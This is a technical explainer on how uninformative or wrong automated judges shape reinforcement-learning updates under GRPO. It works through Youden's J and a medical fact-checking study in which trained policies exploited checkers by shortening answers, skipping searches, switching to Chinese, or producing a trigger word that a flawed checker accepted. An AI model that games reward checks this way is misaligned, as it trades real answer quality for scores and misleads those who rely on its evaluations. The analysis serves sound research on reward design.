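# Uninformative Automated Judges and What Training on Them Optimizes

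## How an uninformative judge differs from a wrong one

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, something outside the model assigns it a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after a model has learned to write from large collections of text, mostly to improve its reasoning, its programming or its work as an agent. Even a small run needs more than a hundred thousand rewards, so they seldom come from people. They come from software, called an automated judge. The judge can be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a piece of code, a fact checker, a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer), or a second language model instructed to grade the first.

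*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of mistakes made by judges. In one study, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. In another, language-model judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. A judge can also fail in a different way, by giving nearly every answer the same verdict or by giving verdicts that have nothing to do with quality. Such a judge is uninformative, and it affects a model in training differently from a judge that rewards bad answers because of how training turns scores into changes to the model.

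### From scores to updates

In the vocabulary of the field, the model in training is the policy, and each answer that it writes is a rollout. Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the original work and often 8 or 16 since. The judge scores every rollout. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

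Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from r̄. The optimizer raises the probability of a rollout's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so a rollout that scores 0.9 is not reinforced if the other seven in its group also score 0.9.

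If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, they form a zero-variance group. Every rᵢ equals r̄, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, which would leave the fraction undefined, so implementations either add a small constant to σ or, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) do in *ExTra*, set the advantage to zero by convention. Either way, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy. This is true whether the shared score is high or low and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds, however many of the rollouts were wrong. The policy may still move a little on such a prompt, because the training objective often includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

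Zero-variance groups are common even under a good judge. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same verdict with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems with recorded pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With eight rollouts, 44% of the groups would provide no training signal. About 11% of the problems would provide none at any group size, because the model had solved them in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

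### Uninformative judges and wrong ones

Signal collapse occurs when a judge returns one label for nearly every input, whatever the evidence. It produces these silent groups on easy and hard prompts alike. Pure collapse wastes compute but is otherwise harmless, because the rewards are constant, the advantages are zero, and the KL penalty holds the policy in place. Pure collapse is rare, though, and the few verdicts that differ from the usual label matter a good deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

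Saturation, where a judge gives nearly everything full marks, affects GRPO much as near-universal zeros do, because subtracting the group average leaves zero advantage whether all eight rollouts score one or zero. In practice, it differs in two ways. The rare exception is a failure, so training pushes the policy away from that response instead of towards a rare success. The judge may also be right, since a flawless answer key gives every rollout full marks once the policy has mastered a problem. But a lenient grader gives the same marks to a policy that has mastered nothing, and the scores alone cannot separate these cases. Whether a judge informs training therefore depends on the policy and the prompts as well as on the judge.

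Verdicts unrelated to quality are harder to notice. If a judge effectively flips a fair coin for each rollout, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both verdicts, the advantages have their usual size, and the model changes at every step. But some groups happen to reward correct answers and others incorrect ones, so over many groups the pushes for and against correctness cancel out.

A wrong judge gives worse answers higher scores on average. As with a coin-flip judge, each group contains a mix of high and low scores, and the advantages are of ordinary size. But the wrong judge's updates tend to push the policy in the same direction, so they add up, and more training makes the policy worse.

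### Youden's J

For judges that only accept or reject, a statistic from 1950 puts these cases on one scale. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Youden's J is the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect judge accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one, so J = 1. A judge that accepts everything has TPR = FPR = 1, so J = 0, and J is also 0 for a judge that rejects everything or decides by coin flip. A judge with J below 0 accepts incorrect answers more readily than correct ones, and J reaches −1 when it gets every verdict wrong. Most working judges fall between 0 and 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) places weak test suites in this range because they pass too many faulty programs but still separate correct programs from faulty ones on average.

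J matters for training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. An incorrect answer then receives an average reward of FPR, and a correct one receives FPR + J. The subtraction removes the part that both have in common, as Gupta and Joshi explain, and leaves J as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. Dividing by σ rescales that difference but cannot change its sign.

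Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this by corrupting a sound judge on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem, and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random, at rates that they chose to produce a given J. They switched the KL penalty off so that only the reward would act. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

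| J | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The last two rows show the difference between an uninformative judge and a wrong one. Training on coin-flip verdicts left the model about where it had started. Training on verdicts only slightly worse than a coin flip, with 60% of the incorrect programs accepted instead of 50%, wiped out nearly all of its ability. Truncation may explain some of that drop. Rad and colleagues point out that a deteriorating model can start to write answers that exceed the length limit, and their training software gave truncated answers zero reward, whether or not they were correct. The experiment also covers only one model and one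 kind of task. Still, the sign of J correctly predicts the direction of change in every row.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones, a difference J does not capture. A bigger omission is any pattern in the errors. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, but a policy can learn to provoke only systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger, "python". Training ended at 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. If few early answers contain the trigger, such a flaw will barely affect a J measured before training.

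### Why J and reward variance come apart

Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among the policy's answers to one prompt. Computing it requires only the scores. J compares the scores with the truth, so computing it also requires knowing which answers were correct. People usually estimate J over many prompts. A judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

For accept-or-reject verdicts the connection is exact. If a share a of the policy's answers to a prompt is correct, and the errors again depend only on correctness, then

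reward variance = a · TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − a) · FPR(1 − FPR) + J² · a(1 − a)

The first two terms are noise, which arises because the judge accepts some correct answers and rejects others, and does the same with incorrect ones. Only the J² term reflects a difference in how the judge treats correct and incorrect answers, and because J is squared, the term is the same whether the judge favors correct answers or incorrect ones. The figures below for several judges assume that half the answers are correct.

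| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.128 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.250 |
| Accepts 3% at random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.029 |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Slightly inverted | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.248 |

Variance determines whether there is an update, and J determines whether the updates, taken together, favour correct answers. The perfect judge and the coin have the same variance, and the slightly inverted judge nearly matches them, so someone who watched only the spread of scores during a run would think all three were healthy. Relying on J alone can also mislead. A perfect judge has a J of 1 over all prompts, but on a prompt that the policy always solves, a = 1 and the variance is zero, so the judge's accuracy has no effect on that update.

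### A judge that returns "neutral" 97% of the time

Suppose a fact checker has a 0.97 probability of labelling an answer "neutral", which earns a reward of 0, and otherwise gives a reward of 1. Each verdict is independent of the answer's content and of the other verdicts. The 0.97 comes from *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* by Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in which a medical checker labelled over 97% of claims neutral. The policy writes eight answers per prompt.

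All eight verdicts are neutral with probability 0.97⁸, or 78.4%, and the chance that all eight are 1 is less than one in a trillion. The verdicts therefore differ in about 21.6% of groups. Over 1,000 prompts, the policy writes 8,000 rollouts, and about 240 of them earn a reward. These are spread over about 216 groups, about 194 of which contain only one rewarded rollout. So a judge that departs from its usual label in 3% of cases still produces an update on more than a fifth of the prompts.

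Take one of those 194 groups, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The average is 1/8, or 0.125. The rewarded rollout lies 0.875 above it and each of the others 0.125 below. The squared distances add up to 0.875, their average over eight rollouts is 0.109, and the square root of that is σ = 0.331. The advantages follow:

- rewarded rollout: 0.875 / 0.331 = √7 ≈ 2.65
- each of the other seven: −0.125 / 0.331 = −1/√7 ≈ −0.38

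In a group of G rollouts, a lone success receives an advantage of √(G − 1). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 16 rollouts, where the lone success receives √15, or 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group receives 1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G produces slightly smaller numbers, such as 2.47 instead of 2.65 for a group of eight.) The pattern reverses when nearly all rollouts succeed. With seven rewards of 1 and a single 0, the failure receives −2.65 and each success 0.38. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports this pattern in training. As accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero, while the failures became fewer and received increasingly large negative advantages.

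The size of the differing reward doesn't affect any of this. If the exceptional verdict gives a reward of c instead of 1, the average becomes c/8, the rewarded rollout lies 7c/8 above it, and the standard deviation is c√7/8. Dividing 7c/8 by the standard deviation cancels c and leaves √7 again. A reward of 0.01 in a group of zeros therefore has the same effect as a reward of 1, and so does a score of 0.51 where the other seven rollouts got 0.50. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a study of models that recommend films, books and music. One of their candidate rewards was the fraction of human respondents who had named the same title. In a group with a single hit, a title that one person out of 40 had named got the same advantage as a title that all 40 had named. One of their models diverged under this reward after about 850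 steps. Another trained normally once they controlled the length of its lists, and they regard the fortyfold amplification as a worst case. The cancellation weakens for very small rewards because they, like many others, add 0.0001 to the standard deviation. With eight rollouts, a reward of 0.01 still yields an advantage of 2.57, and the advantage drops to half its full value only when the reward is around 0.0003.

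So the strength of the update depends on how many rollouts got the differing verdict, not on the size of the reward or the reason for it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the irrelevance of the reason with multiple-choice questions, where a rollout that guessed the right option gets the same advantage as one that reasoned its way there. GRPO's clipping does little to limit the update. It keeps steps small by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, but it doesn't cap the advantage. At the first update after sampling, that ratio is close to 1, so the full advantage of 2.65 goes through.

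What the policy learns from these updates depends on what the rewarded rollouts have in common. A single group can't show which feature caused the verdict, so the optimizer makes everything in the lone rewarded rollout more likely, including its facts, length and opening words. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) finds such updates noisy because the positive side of the comparison rests on one sample. Over many groups, the effects of accidental features tend to cancel, while the effects of recurring features accumulate. In the example, the verdicts are random, so no feature recurs and the 216 updates amount to a random walk.

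Suppose instead that the judge rewards only answers that copy a sentence word for word from the source text, and that 3% of the policy's answers do so at the start. The numbers above stay the same (97% neutral, 21.6% of groups mixed, an advantage of 2.65), but all 216 updates now favour copying. As copying spreads, more groups contain an instance of it. Once a tenth of the answers copy, 57% of groups are mixed, and copying keeps spreading until nearly every answer does it and most groups again give no signal, because all their answers get the top score. If copied answers happen to be better, training on this judge has improved the policy. If they are worse, it has had the effect of training on a wrong judge. J would have given little warning in either case, because when half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts only 3% of all answers must have a J between −0.06 and 0.06.

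### Without the division

Some developers leave out σ and use the plain difference rᵢ − r̄ as the advantage. Dr. GRPO does this. It is the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which objects that dividing by σ weights questions unequally according to their difficulty. Every rollout in a unanimous group still gets an advantage of zero, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes, because its reward equals the group mean. In the example, the lone rewarded rollout now gets 0.875 and the others −0.125. These advantages are about a third of their previous size but in the same proportion, so the group still pushes the policy in the same direction.

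Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, changes how much a group with one differing verdict counts relative to others in the batch, but the change is modest for full-sized rewards. Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards, the GRPO update from one group equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the rewarded rollouts and that of the unrewarded ones. Without the division, the factor is σ². An evenly split group has σ = 0.5, and a group of eight with one differing verdict has σ = 0.331. The second group therefore has about 66% of the first group's weight with the division and about 44% without it.

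The difference is large for small rewards, because c no longer cancels. A stray reward of 0.01 among seven zeros produces an undivided advantage of 0.00875, and its group has about 1/230 the weight of a group split evenly between rewards of 0 and 1. With the division, the stray reward's group would have 66% of the evenly split group's weight. Leaving out σ therefore protects a run against tiny score differences as long as other prompts in the batch supply large ones. It protects much less when every reward in the run is nearly equal, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients and so undo much of the reduction.

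## A medical fact checker that called almost every claim neutral

The checker in the worked example, which gave neutral verdicts 97% of the time, comes from an experiment that Ji and colleagues published in May 2026. They trained a language model to answer medical questions and based part of its reward on whether the medical literature supported its claims. They then repeated the training with other checkers. One found support for almost no claims, and another for almost all of them. With the second, the model began to write very short answers, stopped looking things up and drifted into Chinese.

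All of these checkers perform natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if it conflicts with the hypothesis, and neutral if it does neither. In fact checking, the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim.

### Entailment rewards before 2026

Researchers first used entailment as a reward in text summarization, since a good summary should follow from its article. In 2018 Pasunuru and Bansal rewarded a summarizer partly for entailment between its summary and a reference summary. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used the article itself as the premise instead of a reference summary. Its reward was the log probability that an 11-billion-parameter NLI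 model gave to entailment, and it also used a KL penalty.

On BBC news articles, the share of summaries that the NLI model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who had to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article, accepted 27.3% before this training and 56.6% after it. So the summaries did become more faithful, but the raters still accepted far fewer of them than the NLI model did. The policy improved partly by leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had flipped during training, and in 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. By the end of training, their smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries half as long as the references.

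### The medical agent and its reward

Ji and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on 1,513 questions from consumer-health services and biomedical research. The agent can search a large index of medical texts, which returns five passages at a time, and it can send a draft to the checker. The software also checks the final answer automatically. The checker splits an answer into claims and labels each one against the retrieved passages. The reward for a rollout is

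R = r_base × (1 + αφ) + P

Here r_base scores the answer itself, φ summarizes the checker's verdicts, and α sets the checker's weight, which is 1 in the main runs. P is −0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags, −0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters, and otherwise 0. For an answer with K claims,

φ = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_K p_K) / K

where p is the checker's confidence in its label for a claim, and s is 1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. If every claim is neutral, φ is 0 and the multiplier (1 + αφ) is 1. The answer then earns r_base + P, exactly what it would have earned without a checker. The checker's confidence makes no difference here, because a claim that is barely neutral and one that is certainly neutral both contribute zero.

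The base reward gives 58% of its weight to exact agreement with the reference answer, 25% to word overlap with it (token F1), and 17% to a format score, which an answer gets in full once it reaches 80 characters. The agent's answers run to 200–400 characters and the references to more than 500, so exact agreement must be very rare. The typical overlap is about 0.2, so a typical answer has a base reward of about 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.167 = 0.217, and more than three quarters of that comes from being long enough.

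This weakens a safeguard in the design. The checker's score multiplies the base reward rather than adding to it, so that well-supported claims cannot make up for a wrong answer. That works if a wrong answer has a base reward near zero, but an 80-character answer with no overlap still has a base reward of 0.167. If the checker confidently labels all its claims as entailed, the multiplier doubles this to 0.333, and the answer scores higher than a typical one with neutral claims.

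### Four checkers

The four checkers differ in how they find claims and how they label them:

- **Likelihood-NLI** treats each sentence as a claim. It takes its label from the probabilities that Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, assigns to the possible verdicts.
- **MedNLI-Cls** also works sentence by sentence, but uses a small classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on about 11,000 labelled pairs of clinical sentences.
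- **Hybrid** has OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini split the answer into single facts, then labels them with the Likelihood-NLI scorer.
- **GPT-NLI** gives both jobs to GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discourages neutral verdicts.

The table gives averages over four test sets with 1,479 questions in all. BERTScore measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer written by a physician.

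| Checker used in training | Claims entailed | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Likelihood-NLI | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| MedNLI-Cls | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Hybrid | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-NLI | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

Likelihood-NLI labelled 97–99% of claims neutral. Ji and colleagues blame this signal collapse on the use of log-probabilities, because the trained classifier produced a mix of labels on the same pairs of claims and evidence. They then repaired the collapsed checker step by step:

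| Setup | Claims entailed |
|---|---|
| Original Likelihood-NLI | 0% |
| Evidence limit raised from 256 to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini also extracts the claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also labels them | 65.6–77.5% |

The original limit had cut the retrieved passages to one or two sentences, often removing the text that supported a claim. Splitting answers by sentence had produced hypotheses containing several facts, and a passage must support every fact to entail the hypothesis. Ji and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a bias towards neutral in log-probability scoring itself.

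The chain doesn't clearly show what was wrong with the checker. An appendix lists a later checkpoint with the longer evidence, where the checker still found no support and labelled at least 97% of claims neutral. Hybrid reached 75.8%, but the third row of the chain shows 37.5% for the same combination of GPT-4o-mini's claims and log-probability labels. The second repair added only 1.8 points. The last repair replaced the model, the prompt and the scoring method at once, so it can't show that the scoring method was at fault.

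Earlier summarization work by Roit and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that log-probabilities caused the collapse. They also used log-probabilities, and their reward did not collapse. But their NLI model had been trained on entailment, and they used the probability itself as the reward instead of the winning label, so two summaries labeled as not entailed could still earn different rewards. A general medical model without that training, combined with a formula that turns every neutral label into a zero, could explain the collapse. Ji and colleagues could have tested this by training Meditron on the same sentence pairs as the classifier, or by rewarding its probability of entailment directly.

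They do argue that Meditron was capable enough, citing 81.2% accuracy on NLI. That figure comes from *MedRAGChecker*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), and was measured on a version of the model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's labels. Even that version did well only on neutral claims. Its F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score out of 100, was 92.9 for neutral, 46.3 for entailment and 23.4 for contradiction. Its overall accuracy could still be high because neutral claims were so common.

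The classifier's mixed verdicts don't prove that it judges well either. Knowing whether they favour supported claims would require comparing them with the truth, and Ji and colleagues report no human labels for the agent's claims. The classifier also may not have received all the evidence. Ji and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 256 tokens, and models of its kind typically accept no more than 512, but the retrieved evidence could be as long as 768 tokens.

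It is also unclear what the 54.0% measures. Ji and colleagues state that GPT-4o-mini computes the support rates, but the 0% for Likelihood-NLI comes from that checker itself. GPT-4o-mini found support for 80.1% of the same model's claims. Another of their tables also gives 80.1% for MedNLI-Cls, but that row may be a copying error, because its BERTScore and share of valid tags match the figures given elsewhere for Likelihood-NLI too.

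### Why NLI models default to neutral

Neutral is the label for insufficient information, so an NLI model tends to output it whenever evidence is missing or a claim goes beyond the evidence. *MedRAGChecker* gives the example of a single claim that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, can cause bleeding in the gut and is unsafe in kidney failure. A passage that confirms the first two facts but omits the third neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

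More evidence can also hurt performance, because developers train most NLI models on pairs of sentences. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that the premises in two of the standard training sets average 17 and 28 tokens. Their own model could handle somewhat longer premises but lost accuracy above about 400 tokens. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that performance fell sharply beyond 150 words for a model trained on single sentences, but much less for a model trained on longer passages. In *LawngNLI* (2022), a study of legal texts, the best model trained on long premises outperformed the best model without that training by 5 percentage points.

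A common remedy is to divide the evidence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) compared documents and summaries sentence by sentence and combined the scores, which improved detection of inconsistent summaries by 5 points over earlier methods. Schuster and colleagues likewise scored each sentence of a long document separately and kept the strongest verdicts. So the 256-token limit left out supporting passages, and the longer evidence used to fix this made them harder for the model to detect. However, these older studies measured accuracy, and none found close to 97% neutral verdicts.

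The length of the claim also matters. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined SNLI, a large training set with hypotheses written by crowd workers. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed. A model trained on such data can learn to label long hypotheses neutral and short ones entailed without using the premise. If a model with this bias supplied the reward, training would favour short answers.

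Some of the neutral verdicts may also have been right. The agent's training questions came partly from MedRedQA, a set of questions from a medical forum on Reddit, and medical abstracts seldom address one person's symptoms. In *MedRAGChecker*, the neutral share on MedRedQA was 82.1% for one model's answers and 45.1% for another's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both strong judges, gave the same label to only 32.1% of claims on MedRedQA, compared with 96.2% of claims about biomedical abstracts. The instructions to GPT-4.1 in that study also made neutral the default whenever evidence was missing.

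### What the collapsed checker left to optimize

The collapse reduced only the checker's share of the reinforcement-learning gradient to zero, although Ji and colleagues describe the whole gradient as zero. With φ at 0, rollouts in a group still differ in their base reward and penalties, and GRPO magnifies even small differences. Two answers with word overlaps of 0.18 and 0.22 differ by only 0.01 in reward, but in a group whose rewards are otherwise equal, that difference decides which answer the optimizer reinforces. The policy was therefore learning to share words with the reference, to use the tags and to write at least 80 characters.

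The checker may still have influenced training through the few claims it did not call neutral. If it labelled 97–99% of claims neutral and none entailed, it must have labelled the remaining 1–3% contradictions. If an answer has four claims and the checker labels one a contradiction with 90% confidence, φ is −0.34 and a typical reward falls from 0.217 to 0.144. Word overlap would have to drop by 0.29 to lower the reward as much, which is more than the typical answer's entire overlap. At a rate of 3% per claim, about 11% of four-claim answers would contain a contradiction. Ji and colleagues do not report how many groups did, so we can't tell how much these penalties affected training.

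They attribute the good result to format. Models trained with the collapsed checker wrapped 98.9% of their answers in valid tags, compared with 58.6% for models trained with search alone, and had a BERTScore of 0.595 compared with 0.537. The automatic check requires an answer that software can parse, whatever verdict it gives. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 80.1% suggests that the policy also made claims the literature supports, although the checker had never rewarded it for doing so.

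One of their experiments comes close to testing this explanation. They kept the checking loop but set α to 0, so the policy went through the checks but got no reward from them. BERTScore was 0.576, compared with 0.558 when they also removed the loop. If the collapsed checker contributed only format, it should also have scored 0.576. It scored 0.599, or 0.605 when the agent had a search budget based on question difficulty, as it did in the α = 0 run. So a checker that supposedly gave no signal improved on the unrewarded loop by 0.029, while the classifier improved on it by 0.024.

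The stray contradictions could account for that. So could the length of training, which varied from 93 to 377 steps across runs, or plain chance, since each setting had a single seed. The runs with other values of α make chance look likely:

| Weight of the MedNLI-Cls reward (α) | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.191 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.142 |

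The reward did worse at half weight than at full weight or when it was left out, which is hard to explain by any property of the checker. If repeated runs vary by several hundredths, the 0.001 gap between the collapsed checker and the classifier is meaningless, and so is the 0.009 gap between the classifier and GPT-NLI. Ji and colleagues concede that the second gap could be noise but still regard the order of the two as robust, which the sweep does little to support. Their experiment shows that one checker labelled nearly everything neutral during training and that others did not, but it doesn't show that this made the answers worse.

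### What followed with a stronger checker

With GPT-NLI as the judge, the checker's reward rose quickly and then levelled off near step 50. Answers became shorter from about step 60. Searches dropped off around step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140. Training with the classifier showed none of these changes. Ji and colleagues also tried to block the shortcuts one at a time:

| Setup | What the policy did |
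|---|---|
| GPT-NLI alone | Answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters on average |
| Penalty for missing tags and very short answers | Length recovered to 216, but 98% of samples involved no search |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% searched, but length fell back to 141 |
| Limits on searches and turns by question difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Chinese disappeared |

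The formula for φ helps explain the short answers. It averages over claims, so an answer with one entailed claim scores as high as an answer with six, and each extra claim adds a risk that one is not entailed. If each claim has a 95% chance of entailment, a one-claim answer is fully entailed 95% of the time and a six-claim answer 74% of the time. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the policy replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker extracted one claim from this and marked it entailed.

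The timing is consistent with saturation, in which training mainly pushes the policy away from rare failures. Saying less is an easy way to avoid them. Ji and colleagues suggest that answering in Chinese was another, because the checker's prompt was written for English. A Chinese answer shares hardly any words with an English reference, but word overlap makes up less than a quarter of a typical base reward, so switching to Chinese could lower that reward only modestly. It is harder to explain why skipping the search helped, because without retrieved passages the checker has no evidence to compare a claim with.

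Ji and colleagues conclude that a strong verification signal is fundamentally unstable in this kind of training and that a moderate one is safer. The shortcuts are well documented, and the changes in length and language are too large to be noise, but the evidence for the general rule is much weaker. GPT-NLI differed from the classifier in its prompt, claim extraction method and underlying model, as well as in how often it found support. Hybrid had the worst BERTScore of the four checkers, though its signal was weaker than GPT-NLI's. The GPT-NLI model in the main comparison searched 0.94 times per question, so it was evidently not the one that stopped searching, and its score of 0.591 doesn't measure how much damage the shortcuts did. With every countermeasure in place, GPT-NLI reached 0.601.

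### The same checker with another policy

Ji and colleagues repeated some of the runs with other models. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the MedNLI-Cls classifier labeled 85.3% of claims as entailed, compared with 54.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the strength of a signal depends on both the policy and the checker. The policy matters because it writes its own claims and retrieves its own evidence. A support rate measured on one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to training another. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables disagree about Qwen3-4B in other rows. For Hybrid, one table gives 53.2% support and another gives 93.0%.

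The classifier judged 85.3% of claims to be entailed, about the same share as GPT-NLI had with the larger model, yet the shortcuts did not appear. All the answers had valid tags, and word overlap was 0.217, about the same as before. So the share of entailed claims did not predict whether the policy would exploit the checker. Ji and colleagues suggest that smaller policies can reach fewer shortcuts. In Roit and colleagues' summarization experiments, however, the smallest policy degenerated, while those with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries close to the original length. Roit and colleagues suspect that larger models generalize better and that the KL penalty constrains them more. The kind of checker may matter more than the size of the policy. When Ji and colleagues paired GPT-NLI with Llama-3.1-8B, only half of the answers had valid tags and BERTScore fell to 0.437,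 well below the untrained Qwen model's.

### EvidenceRL and VERITAS

Two related systems had more success with rewards for supported claims. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. For the medical task, it used a classifier much like MedNLI-Cls but scored each explanation by the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. This score still varies when neutral is the most likely label. An explanation with probabilities of 0.30 for entailment and 0.05 for contradiction scores 0.25, and one with 0.10 and 0.05 scores 0.05. The formula of Ji and colleagues would give both explanations zero.

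They also kept the premises short by giving the classifier the patient's main complaint and history with only one other section of the record at a time, such as the imaging report. The strongest verdict in either direction counts. The total reward is a weighted sum, with format and correctness each weighted 1 and grounding (support from evidence) weighted 2. In a sum, good grounding can make up for a wrong diagnosis, a risk Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid by multiplying.

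Tamo and colleagues measured that trade-off by training with and without the grounding reward. Diagnostic F1 is scored out of 100, and grounding is scored from −1 to 1.

| Model | F1 without | F1 with | Grounding without | Grounding with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 0.564 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 46.8 | 0.394 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.2 | 49.3 | 0.258 | 0.380 |

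The grounding reward worked, though it lowered diagnostic F1 by 3 to 5 points. But the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the grounding, so the policy could have learned to exploit its errors. Tamo and colleagues therefore scored the trained models again with a different NLI model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for all five models, by between 1 and 16 points. The largest of these gains had been about 30 points under the original classifier. The researchers attribute the difference to the second model's lack of biomedical training, though some of it could come from the policy adapting to the first classifier.

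In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce VERITAS, which rewards a general search agent for reasoning that follows from what it has retrieved. They considered using an NLI model to check whether the final answer follows from the reasoning before it, but the model often returned "no entailment" for short answers that plainly did follow. On one set of questions, the NLI model accepted 46.1% of an existing agent's answers, while a simple search for the answer's text in the reasoning accepted 77.4%. They used the text search instead. To judge whether the reasoning used the retrieved evidence, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on labels from Claude, and it agreed with a human on 91 of 100 test cases.

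These rewards had small weights, 0.05 for using the evidence and 0.02 for answers that follow from the reasoning, against 1 for a correct answer. Xu and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't magnify such small amounts by dividing by a group's standard deviation. They also left the new rewards out for the first pass through the data and then phased them in. Applying the evidence reward from the start instead raised its score from 0.697 to 0.766 but lowered the share of correct answers from 44.7% to 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but it is mild, since the agent trained without any such reward answered 43.1% correctly.

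Format rewards also had side effects. An earlier version of the search agent, trained with a format reward, answered about as many questions correctly as the version without one. But it often went from one search to the next without discussing what it had found, and it scored 0.363 for using the evidence, compared with 0.608 for the version without the reward. A policy that learns format from a checker that calls almost every claim neutral could pick up similar habits, and neither BERTScore nor the share of valid tags would reveal them.

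Xu and colleagues also repeated their main run with three seeds, which gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5% correct. All three beat the 43.1% of the agent without the evidence reward, so the gain is unlikely to be due to one lucky run.

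## An accurate reward model that barely separates answers

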